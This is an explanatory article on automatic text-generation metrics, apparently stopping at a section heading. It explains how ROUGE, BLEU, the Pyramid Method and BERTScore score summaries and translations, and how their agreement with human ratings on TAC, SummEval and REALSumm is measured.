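# BERTScore and QAEval: how they score generated text and how well they agree with human ratings

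## N-gram overlap, human ratings and how agreement between them is measured

BERTScore and QAEval are automatic metrics for machine-generated text. Each compares a generated text with one that a person wrote for the same task, and returns a score that stands in for a human judge's rating. Researchers use such scores because they compare summarization and translation models constantly, and human judges are slow and expensive. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization workshops sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would take over 3,000 hours of work. The usual substitute has long been to count the words and phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore (2019) instead compares learned representations of the words, and QAEval (2020) checks how many questions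 about the human-written text can be answered from the generated one. Both were designed to give credit for the same information in different words, which a count of shared words cannot do.

The candidate is the machine-written text being evaluated, and the reference is the human-written text it is compared with. A system is a model that produces candidates for many input documents, so an evaluation of 16 systems on 100 articles involves 1,600 candidates. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For example, "cars" is a unigram and "foreign cars" is a bigram.

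### Counting shared words

Metrics of the older kind ask how many n-grams occur in both texts, and then divide. Precision divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate, recall by the number in the reference:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the candidate}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

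Precision and recall are each easy to inflate on their own. A candidate that copies the whole article will have high recall, and a candidate with just one word that appears in the reference will have perfect precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is closer to the lower one.

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is the standard family of overlap metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared unigrams and ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that subsequence by the length of the reference for recall, or by the length of the candidate for precision.

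Lin shows how the variants differ with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words and one of its three bigrams, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score them equally, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", because it counts only one longest common subsequence and ignores the other matching phrase. ROUGE-2 handles that candidate better, matching two of the three bigrams.

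When there are several references, Lin's definition takes the candidate's highest score against any one of them. The software instead leaves out one reference at a time, takes the highest score against the rest, and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison between systems and human writers when the only human summaries available are the references themselves.

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall only. Later versions of the software added precision and F1, and published results now often use F1. Cohan and Goharian (2016) point out in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* that the correlations with human judgment in Lin's paper are for the recall versions, and that nobody reported a new evaluation when precision was added.

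The standard metric for machine translation is BLEU, which is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram occurrence in the reference can be matched only once. BLEU calculates precision separately for each n, usually from 1 to 4, summing the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and then takes the geometric mean of the four results. It also applies a brevity penalty, because precision alone would favour very short output.

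All of these metrics can score a paraphrase below a sentence with a different meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". One candidate, "people like visiting places abroad", is about tourism, and the other, "consumers prefer imported cars", is a paraphrase. On ROUGE-1, the tourism sentence shares two words with the reference ("people" and "like"), for a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.44. The paraphrase shares only "cars", for a precision and recall of 1/4 each and an F1 of 0.25. The gap widens with bigrams, because "people like" matches and gives the tourism sentence a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.29, while the paraphrase gets zero. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of BLEU and of METEOR, a translation metric that allows some matching of synonyms.

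"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also criticizes n-gram metrics for being insensitive to word order. If the reference says "A because B" and the candidate says "B because A", a metric that compares two words at a time lowers the score only slightly when A and B are long phrases, because nearly all the bigrams still match.

Examples invented to illustrate a fault cannot show how often it does damage. A hundred-word summary offers many more chances of a match than a four-word sentence, and errors on single texts may cancel out when scores are averaged over dozens of documents. Lin's own tests, which used only newswire from the DUC data, compared systems' average ROUGE scores with their average human scores, and Cohan and Goharian describe the resulting correlations as high. When Cohan and Goharian ran nine summarization methods on 20 biomedical articles, they found weak correlations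 between ROUGE and human scores, and large differences between ROUGE variants. Whether counting matching words is good enough therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on which human scores are taken as the standard.

### What the human judges rate

A summary can be judged on content quality, which is whether it contains the information it should, and on faithfulness, which is whether its statements are consistent with the source document. A summary of a football report that mentions only the attendance can be faithful but have poor content quality, while one that gets the score, the scorer and the stakes right but names the wrong opponent covers most of the important content and is unfaithful. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, which introduces QAEval, and aim to measure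 only content quality. They assume that faithfulness is not a problem in their test data because the summaries either consist of sentences copied from the source or received fairly high ratings for faithfulness.

The simplest way to get a human score for content is to ask an assessor for a single overall grade. In the responsiveness method, which DUC introduced in 2003, the assessor reads the source and the summary and grades the summary, often on how well it meets an information need stated in the task description. SummEval's relevance rating is a similar overall grade for how well the summary selects important content, with a deduction for redundancy and excess. These methods don't require a reference summary, but their scores depend heavily on the individual judge.

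The Pyramid Method breaks that one large judgment into many small ones. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau start from the observation that a text has no single best summary, and that different people's summaries will share some facts but not others. Annotators read a set of human summaries of the same material and mark every stretch of text, no longer than a clause, that expresses a particular fact. Stretches that express the same fact form one summary content unit (SCU), whose weight is the number of human summaries that contain it.

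Their example comes from four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mention that two Libyans were officially accused, in wordings from "two Libyans indicted" to "two Libyans, accused", so that SCU has weight 4. Three of them date the indictment to 1991, which gives another SCU, with weight 3. The rest of the four sentences contributes to nine more SCUs. Four summaries of 100 words each yield about 34 to 40 SCUs, and ten yield about 60. The method is named after a pyramid because few facts occur in every summary and many occur in only one.

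To score a candidate, an annotator finds the SCUs that it contains and adds up their weights. The score is that sum divided by the largest sum that a summary with the same number of SCUs could have reached:

$$\text{Pyramid score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i \cdot D_i}{\text{Max}}$$

Here n is the number of human summaries and D_i is the number of SCUs of weight i in the candidate. Suppose a pyramid from four summaries has two SCUs of weight 4 and four of weight 3. An ideal summary with room for four SCUs contains both SCUs of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A candidate that contains one SCU of weight 4, one of weight 3, one of weight 1 and one fact found in none of the human summaries totals 8 and scores 8/14, or 0.57.

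Different annotators apply the method fairly consistently. Nenkova and Passonneau independently annotated the same summaries and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores are much less stable when the pyramid is built from few human summaries. With only one, a candidate's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary was used, and Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that 100-word summaries need a pyramid built from at least five.

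The Pyramid Method is expensive because it needs trained annotators, and few datasets use it in full. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) adapted it for crowd workers in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*. Two workers read each reference, and each extracts eight short factual statements. The researchers remove duplicates within a reference, pool the statements from all references for a topic, and draw a sample of 32. They do not merge statements that express the same fact in different references, which untrained workers find hard. Instead of using explicit weights, the method relies on recurring facts being more likely to enter the sample, perhaps more than once. Five other workers then judge whether a reader could infer each statement from the candidate. The researchers drop workers who disagree too much with the rest and take the majority judgment, counting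 a tie as absent. The score is the percentage of statements judged present.

Shapira and colleagues tested the shortcut by comparing it with the original expert Pyramid scores for the systems of DUC 2005 and 2006. In 2006 the correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement. Experts' responsiveness grades had a correlation of only 0.60 with the same Pyramid scores, and 0.40 when the researchers compared system rankings instead of scores. In 2005 the shortcut and the responsiveness grades both had correlations of about 0.8 with the Pyramid scores. As in 2006, two human standards for content can disagree substantially about which systems are better, even when experts apply both to the same summaries, so an automatic metric may agree closely with one and only loosely with the other.

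### The rated summaries

Most of the evidence on BERTScore and QAEval as metrics for summaries comes from three collections of rated summaries: TAC'08, along with its companion TAC'09, SummEval, and REALSumm.

The two older sets come from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), NIST's successor to DUC. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2009) lists 48 topics, each with 20 news articles in chronological order. Systems wrote a 100-word summary of the first ten articles, then another of the remaining ten for a reader who had already read the first ten. Four people wrote reference summaries. Dang and Owczarzak report that participants submitted 71 runs, of which NIST assessors graded 57 by hand. Deutsch and colleagues count 58 systems in the 2008 data and use 48 inputs; for 2009 they have 55 systems and 44 inputs. The systems were extractive, meaning they built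 summaries by copying sentences from the source.

NIST's *TAC2008 overview* lists three manual scores: the Pyramid, overall readability and overall responsiveness. In 2009 NIST also ran a competition for metrics, and in its *TAC 2009 AESOP Task Guidelines* it asked entrants for scores that would correlate with the Pyramid, responsiveness, or both. Deutsch and colleagues use responsiveness, rated from 1 to 5, as the human standard in their tests of QAEval, so they can test the Pyramid against it alongside the automatic metrics.

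SummEval and REALSumm both draw on CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles and the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published beside them. Each article has one set of highlights, which serves as the reference summary.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 of these articles at random and had people grade the output of 16 systems, some extractive and some abstractive (free to use new wording). Three experts and five crowd workers graded every summary from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities:

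- coherence, how well the sentences build on one another;
- consistency, the agreement of the summary's facts with the source, which is faithfulness under another name;
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences;
- relevance, the selection of important content.

The experts had all written on summarization, but their alpha after one round was only 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues then showed them the other experts' grades and asked them to review the cases where one grade differed from the rest, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that gain must reflect the experts moving their grades towards one another's, a risk Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. The correlation between their grades and the crowd's was close to zero. Studies of metrics on SummEval normally use the expert grades, with the relevance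 scores as the measure of content quality.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected summaries for REALSumm from 25 systems at or near the top of the field, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. To cover both easy and hard articles, they sorted the test set into five bins by how highly a metric scored the systems' summaries and drew four articles from each bin. They did this for each of five metrics, which gave 100 articles.

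For their human ratings, Bhandari and colleagues adapted the lightweight Pyramid method to a single reference. They wrote the SCUs themselves, about ten or eleven per reference and never more than 16, and four crowd workers judged each summary. One article reports Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto, and its reference has 13 SCUs. The summary by BART, an abstractive system, contains seven of them, a share of 0.54. Workers marked as present that Bayern won in the Champions League, which BART's text only implies, and marked as missing that the team reached the semi-finals and that Thomas Müller led the celebrations with a megaphone. For each document, the researchers discarded the judgments of the worker who most often disagreed with the majority. This left 7,742 of 10,000 judgments, with an alpha of 0.66.

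A score of this kind measures only recall. It doesn't fall when a candidate adds a false or pointless sentence, and it gives every fact in the single reference equal weight. Nenkova and Passonneau's findings about pyramids built from a single summary suggest that REALSumm's human scores for individual summaries depend a good deal on who wrote the reference. Averages over 100 articles should depend on this less.

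| Dataset | Systems | Inputs | References per input | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC'08 | 58 | 48 sets of news articles | 4 | Responsiveness (1–5) and Pyramid, by NIST assessors |
| TAC'09 | 55 | 44 sets of news articles | 4 | Responsiveness (1–5) and Pyramid, by NIST assessors |
| SummEval | 16 | 100 CNN/DailyMail articles | 1 (Fabbri and colleagues' own tests use 11) | Four qualities (1–5), by 3 experts and 5 crowd workers |
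| REALSumm | 25 | 100 CNN/DailyMail articles | 1 | Lightweight Pyramid, by 4 crowd workers |

The CNN/DailyMail references are also weak models for a summary. The SummEval experts gave them an average of 3.77 for relevance, against 4.25 for BART and 4.14 for a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. Fabbri and colleagues found that the references often contained links and teasers for other stories, and that their bullet points made an incoherent paragraph when strung together. A metric that measures closeness to such a reference will give a candidate a lower score for differing from it, even where the difference is an improvement.

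### Correlation between a metric and the judges

To test a metric, researchers run it on summaries that people have already rated and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. They commonly use three correlation coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one plots the metric's scores x against the human scores z:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

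Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of scores, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises with the other, whether or not the relationship is linear. Kendall's τ compares the N(N−1)/2 pairs that N systems form. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the judges put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

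Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret. If there are no ties, the metric either orders a pair as the judges do or gets it wrong, and the share of wrong pairs is (1−τ)/2. A τ of 1 means that no pairs are wrong, a τ of 0 means that half are, as expected by chance, and a τ of 0.5 means that a quarter are. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so a τ of 0.5 there means 30 wrong pairs.

The choice of correlation coefficient can matter a lot. Suppose one of 16 systems is broken, and a metric scores it far below the rest, as the judges do, but orders the other 15 at random. Pearson's r can be close to 1, because the broken system's point is so far from the others that a straight line fits the plot well. Kendall's τ will be around 0.125, because the metric orders the 15 pairs that include the broken system correctly and the other 105 only at chance. Bhandari and colleagues report Pearson and Fabbri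 and colleagues report Kendall, which is one reason not to compare their figures directly.

Researchers also have to decide which scores to correlate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the two usual answers. Write $x_i^j$ for the metric's score of system i's summary of document j, and $z_i^j$ for the human score of the same summary, with N systems and M documents. System-level correlation averages over documents and then correlates:

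$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i^1 + \dots + x_i^M}{M}, \qquad \bar{z}_i = \frac{z_i^1 + \dots + z_i^M}{M}, \qquad r_{\text{sys}} = \text{Corr}\big[(\bar{x}_1, \bar{z}_1), \dots, (\bar{x}_N, \bar{z}_N)\big]$$

Summary-level correlation does the same two things in the opposite order. It correlates the scores of the N summaries of one document, and then averages the M results:

$$c_j = \text{Corr}\big[(x_1^j, z_1^j), \dots, (x_N^j, z_N^j)\big], \qquad r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_M}{M}$$

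Corr is the chosen correlation coefficient. A researcher needs a metric with high system-level correlation to tell which of two models summarizes better, and one with high summary-level correlation to pick the better of two summaries of the same article.

The two can differ completely. In a toy example, three systems, A, B and C, each summarize two documents. For each document, the judges give A's summary 3 points, B's 2 and C's 1.

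| System | Judges, both documents | Metric, document 1 | Metric, document 2 | Metric, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The metric puts C above B on document 1 and B above A on document 2. Each document thus has two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, which gives a τ of (2−1)/3, so the summary-level τ is 1/3. Averaging each system's scores over the documents removes both errors and puts A above B and B above C, so the system-level τ is 1. Spearman is also lower at the summary level than at the system level (0.5 against 1), as is Pearson (0.72 against 0.98).

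A metric can rank systems very well even if it orders a third of the pairs of outputs wrongly on every document, provided its errors do not consistently favour the same system. Averaging over documents does not remove a consistent bias. If a metric undervalues paraphrase, it will score a system that paraphrases too low on every document, and adding documents will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

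System-level correlations are also computed from few data points. SummEval contains 1,600 rated summaries, but its system-level correlation uses only 16 pairs of averages, one per system. Reversing the order of two systems changes τ by 1/60.

At the summary level, ties make τ harder to interpret. An SCU count from 0 to 16 allows at most 17 different scores, so some of REALSumm's 25 systems must tie on each document. The same holds for SummEval, where three experts grading from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 different averages for 16 systems. Some versions of τ correct for ties, but with them (1−τ)/2 is no longer exactly the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

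Strictly speaking, an average of correlations is not a correlation. Deutsch and colleagues note this but follow the custom anyway. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) does the same, still using SummEval to test newer evaluators and taking a Spearman correlation per document. Some older work instead pools all the summaries, whatever their source document, and calculates a single coefficient. If some articles are easier to summarize than others, a metric can do well on this pooled test by giving higher scores to summaries of the easy articles, even if it can't tell good and bad summaries of the same article apart.

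## BERTScore: matching words by their embeddings

BERTScore computes precision, recall and F1, as n-gram metrics do, but it measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. It compares every word of the candidate with every word of the reference and averages the similarities of the best matches. The similarities come from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from one of its successors.

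### From words to similarities

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens. Most common words are a single token, while rarer ones are split into several, so "gunman" might become "gun" and "man". The language model then produces a vector for each token. In the model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, each vector is a list of 1,024 numbers.

These vectors are contextual embeddings, so a word's vector depends on the rest of the text. "Like" has one vector in "people like foreign cars" and another in "cars like these". BERT's developers trained it by hiding some of the words in a large body of text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors, whether their meanings are close, as with "foreign" and "imported", or different, as with "Monday" and "Tuesday".

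The similarity $s_{ij}$ of reference token i and candidate token j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j}{|\mathbf{u}_i|\,|\mathbf{v}_j|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and could in principle fall to −1. The software scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand, so it only has to calculate the dot product in the numerator.

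BERTScore then matches tokens greedily. Each token goes to the most similar token of the other text, wherever the other tokens go. Recall is the average similarity over the tokens of the reference x, and precision the average over the tokens of the candidate x̂:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i} s_{ij}$$

Here $|x|$ and $|\hat{x}|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two texts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of R and P, as before. If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for different words, these formulas would give ordinary unigram precision and recall, except that one word could match several times.

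Take the reference "people like foreign cars" again, now with the candidate "people prefer imports". The similarities in this table are invented:

| Reference token | people | prefer | imports | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| like | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| foreign | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| cars | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each row, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.78 + 0.74)/4 = 0.83. Precision is the average of the highest value in each column, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.78)/3 = 0.86. F1 is about 0.845. ROUGE-1 would match only the word "people", for an F1 of 0.29.

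Both "foreign" and "cars" find their best match in "imports". The double match is fair here because "imports" conveys most of the meaning of "foreign cars", but BERTScore doesn't check this. It lets the same word be matched any number of times, so a single vague word can earn credit for every reference word it resembles.

### Word weights, layers and multiple references

A match between two rare words is usually better evidence of shared meaning than a match between "the" and "the". BERTScore therefore has an option to weight each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for tokens that occur in few of the M references in the test set:

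$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right), \qquad R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\text{idf}_i\,\max_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\text{idf}_i}$$

The weight of reference token i is $\text{idf}_i$. Suppose "people" and "like" each occur in 50 of 100 references, and "foreign" and "cars" each occur in 5. Ignoring a small correction for unseen tokens, "people" and "like" each have a weight of 0.69, and "foreign" and "cars" each have a weight of 3.00. Recall in the example drops from 0.83 to 0.79 because the two heavily weighted words have the weakest matches. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little on translations and sometimes didn't help at all. It is off by default in the software.

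The choice of model and of layer within it also matters. BERT and its relatives process text in a stack of layers, each of which produces its own vector for every token. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve models and, for each, picked the layer that agreed best with human ratings of translations from the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The best layers were mostly somewhat past the middle, such as the 9th of 12 in the basic BERT model and the 17th of 24 in the large version of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT. They recommend this version of RoBERTa for English. In XLNet, which has a different design, the best layer came as early as the 7th of 24. Agreement fell sharply in the final layers of all the models.

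These settings are therefore tuned to translated sentences. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that the original paper does not recommend precision, recall or F1 over the others for summaries, so they tested all three. The choice matters a good deal when a summary is incomplete.

If there are several references, BERTScore compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score, so adding references can raise the score but not lower it. A summary with half its facts in one reference and half in another gets no credit for combining them, whereas the Pyramid Method would count both halves.

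### The baseline, and why scores from different set-ups are not comparable

The cosines of contextual embeddings occupy only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. Even unrelated sentences can score 0.8, so that a raw score of 0.845 looks much better than it is. To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, until they had a million pairs for each language and model. They took the average score of these pairs as a baseline b and stretched the scale so that b becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

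$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

With an invented baseline of 0.80, the example's F1 of 0.845 becomes (0.845 − 0.80)/0.20, or about 0.22. A candidate that matches its reference less well than random sentences match each other gets a negative score. Rescaling doesn't change the order of systems or the correlation with human ratings, because it applies the same linear formula to every score.

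Baselines differ widely between embedding models. Zhang and colleagues report a raw F1 of 0.867 for an English-to-German translation system and 0.943 for a German-to-English one. After rescaling, the scores are 0.656 and 0.664. These scores imply baselines of about 0.61 for the German output, which they scored with multilingual BERT, and 0.83 for the English output, which they scored with RoBERTa. Nearly all of the difference between the raw scores therefore came from the embedding model.

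Rescaling aligns only the two ends of the scale, however, so a score of 0.5 may mean different degrees of similarity under two models. The idf weights also change with every test set. Two BERTScores are comparable only if they come from the same model, layer, weighting and number of references, so the software prints a short code recording the configuration, which researchers can publish with their results.

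Zhang and colleagues found no BERTScore configuration that clearly beat all the others. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists dependence on the underlying embeddings as a general weakness of embedding-based metrics. Anyone who switches to a newer model has to choose a layer and calculate a baseline again, and cannot assume that the agreement with human ratings measured with RoBERTa will hold for the new model.

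### Greedy and optimal matching

MoverScore (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) is closely related to BERTScore but limits how much each word can be matched. It gives each word a weight, then moves all the weight from one text's words to the other's so that the average distance between embeddings is as small as possible. In the example, each of the four reference words sends out a quarter of the total weight, and each of the three candidate words takes in a third. "Foreign" and "cars" together send out a half, but "imports" has room for only a third, so the remaining sixth must go to "people" and "prefer", which are poor matches. With the invented similarities and equal weights, the highest possible average similarity is 0.775, compared with a greedy recall of 0.83.

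This is a stricter rule, but it has brought little or no gain in agreement with human raters. Zhao and colleagues reported a mean correlation with ratings of single translated sentences of 0.743 for MoverScore and 0.719 for BERTScore. But MoverScore also used a BERT model with extra training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it combined several layers instead of using one. When Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore the same improvements, the averages over the seven language pairs were 0.739 for greedy matching and 0.737 for optimal matching of single words. Zhao and colleagues also found the two about equal when they compared them on a single BERT layer. They suggest that contextual embeddings already soften the greedy matches, since each vector carries information about the whole sentence.

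### Swapped roles, negation, names and numbers

Greedy matching ignores word order. If embeddings also ignored context, "the gunman killed police" would get a perfect score against "police killed the gunman", because both contain the same words. BERTScore can penalize the reversed roles only because context changes each word's vector.

Zhang and colleagues tested how large that penalty is with PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a set of sentence pairs made by swapping words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" might become "Flights from Florida to New York", which is not a paraphrase. They scored 667 such pairs and, for comparison, 5,000 ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Random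 guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC, ordinary pairs | AUC, word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| BERT classifier trained on ordinary pairs | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| BERT classifier trained on both kinds | – | 0.83 |

On the swapped pairs, BERTScore does far better than the n-gram metrics, which do little better than guessing. Still, its 0.69 means it ranks a false paraphrase above a true one about 31% of the time. Its advantage over guessing is about 30% smaller than on the ordinary pairs, a drop that Zhang and colleagues call slight. The trained classifier's 0.83 suggests that a BERT model can learn to detect more of these swaps than BERTScore's average of greedy matches does.

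BERTScore can miss wrong names and dates because the wrong word often has nearly the same embedding as the right one. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from best to worst, separately by human rating, BERTScore and BLEU, and looked for large disagreements. One translation had "English" instead of "German" in a sentence about poor language knowledge making it difficult to find work. The human raters ranked it 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another gave the day Hungary closed its border as Tuesday instead of Monday. The raters ranked it 413th, BERTScore 135th and BLEU 55th. BERTScore can also rank a good translation too low. It ranked a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in 551st, although the raters ranked it 124th.

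Zhang and colleagues selected these cases for their disagreement, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. Hanna and Bojar (2021) tested BERTScore more systematically in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*. They collected sentences with at least two correct versions and at least one faulty one, used one correct version as the reference, and checked whether another correct version scored higher than the faulty ones.

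Their first dataset contains German sentences that each pose a particular difficulty for translators. BERTScore ranked the correct translation first in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. Most of the sentences had two faulty translations and the rest had one, so random scores would have succeeded about 38% of the time, and BLEU did no better. BERTScore was right every time on ambiguous words, where a mistake usually produces an obviously different word, and in 85.7% of cases on names and terminology. It was right in only 42.9% of cases on function words and 40% on punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative ends in "right?", and a faulty one ends in "are not you?". The dataset is small, and some of these percentages must come from only a handful of sentences. For example, 42.9% could be three out of seven.

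The second dataset shows most clearly when the metric fails. For each German sentence it has a machine translation with errors, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. One machine translation reads "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features". The corrected version adds the missing "who" and "have", while the independent translation begins "Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso". Hanna and Bojar ran the test in two directions:

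- With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore preferred the corrected version to the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error.
- With the corrected version as the reference, it had to choose between the faulty translation, which shares most of its wording, and the independent one, which is correct but worded differently. It chose correctly in only 44% to 50% of cases for every type of error except untranslated words, where it reached 73%.

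Guessing would give 50% accuracy. BLEU did much worse, scoring below 50% in the first direction and below 13% in the second. BERTScore's accuracy in the second direction rose with the number of errors in the faulty translation, so several errors can outweigh a difference in wording, but one or two often don't.

Hanna and Bojar's third dataset consists of sentences by learners of English, with corrections by several annotators. On average, sentences with errors scored slightly lower than the same sentences without them. Sentences with one remaining error averaged 0.841 against a reference by another annotator, compared with 0.850 without the error. For sentences with five errors, the averages were 0.812 with the errors and 0.821 without. These gaps are small compared with the effect of wording. In the second dataset, pairs of correct but independently worded translations averaged 0.587, far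 below the 0.812 for learners' sentences with five errors.

BERTScore did better in a broader set of tests by He and colleagues, but these were easier to pass. They took correct translations and summaries, damaged them in one way at a time, and checked whether the average score fell further as the damage increased. BERTScore passed when they negated sentences, switched names, verbs or nouns around, or changed the order of sentences. But a pass requires only that the average falls, even slightly. More importantly, they compared each damaged text with its own undamaged version, so the wording was otherwise identical. This is like the first of Hanna and Bojar's two directions, in which BERTScore was almost always right. When researchers compare real systems, the outputs differ in both accuracy and wording, and an accurate paraphrase can score lower than a near-copy of the reference with a wrong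 name in it.

He and colleagues also searched automatically for changes to translations that BERTScore would fail to penalize. At each step, their program tried deleting each word or replacing it with one of up to 16 alternatives that a language model suggested or that had similar embeddings, and kept the change that gave the highest score. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%, and changing "He thinks" to "They thinks" raised it by 0.17%. But when they turned these patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the rules did not reliably produce errors that BERTScore missed.

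Oliva and colleagues' 2025 review still lists negation as a weakness of embedding metrics, because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar representations. A high BERTScore is therefore poor evidence that a summary is faithful. This weakness may matter less for measuring content quality if the systems rarely get facts wrong.

### Missing content, copied articles and long texts

BERTScore's F1 can fail to fall when a summary leaves out content, which is a more basic failure than getting a word wrong. He et al. used the published highlights of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles as candidates, with ten other human-written summaries of each article as references, and cut progressively more from the end of each candidate. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to offset it, so F1 did not fall. He et al. think this is because different people's summaries of an article tend to agree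 more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words with the weakest matches. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed the same test. All the metrics passed it on single translated sentences, where the candidate and reference were nearly the same and a missing piece was easier to detect.

Recall alone has the opposite weakness because, as with n-gram recall, a longer candidate offers more chances of a match. When He and colleagues submitted the whole article in place of a summary, recall rose from 0.266 for the genuine highlights to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which lowered F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. (The scores are evidently rescaled, so they can be negative.) He and colleagues advise researchers to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight within F1. Checking that candidates are a reasonable length would catch the copied articles.

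Another test appended up to 30 copies of a candidate's last four words. BERTScore is not among the metrics that gave higher scores to the repetition, even though greedy matching lets repeated words all match the same reference word.

Long texts cause two further problems. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, and the BERTScore software discards the rest. The 100-word TAC summaries and the CNN/DailyMail highlights fit easily, but the later sections of a long report would not affect its score. The best of 200 similarities also tends to be higher than the best of 20, so unrelated long texts probably score higher than unrelated sentences. If so, a baseline calculated from pairs of sentences is too low for documents, and their rescaled scores are too high.

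Oliva and colleagues mention two other difficulties with long texts: the amount of computation and the loss of relationships between sentences. Short texts need little computation. Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 pairs of sentences per second on a single consumer graphics card, and scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. But the number of similarities grows with the product of the two lengths, so comparing two texts of 500 tokens takes 250,000 similarities. The loss of relationships between sentences is harder to fix, because an average over tokens has no term for whether one sentence follows from the last.

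### Reproducibility and social bias

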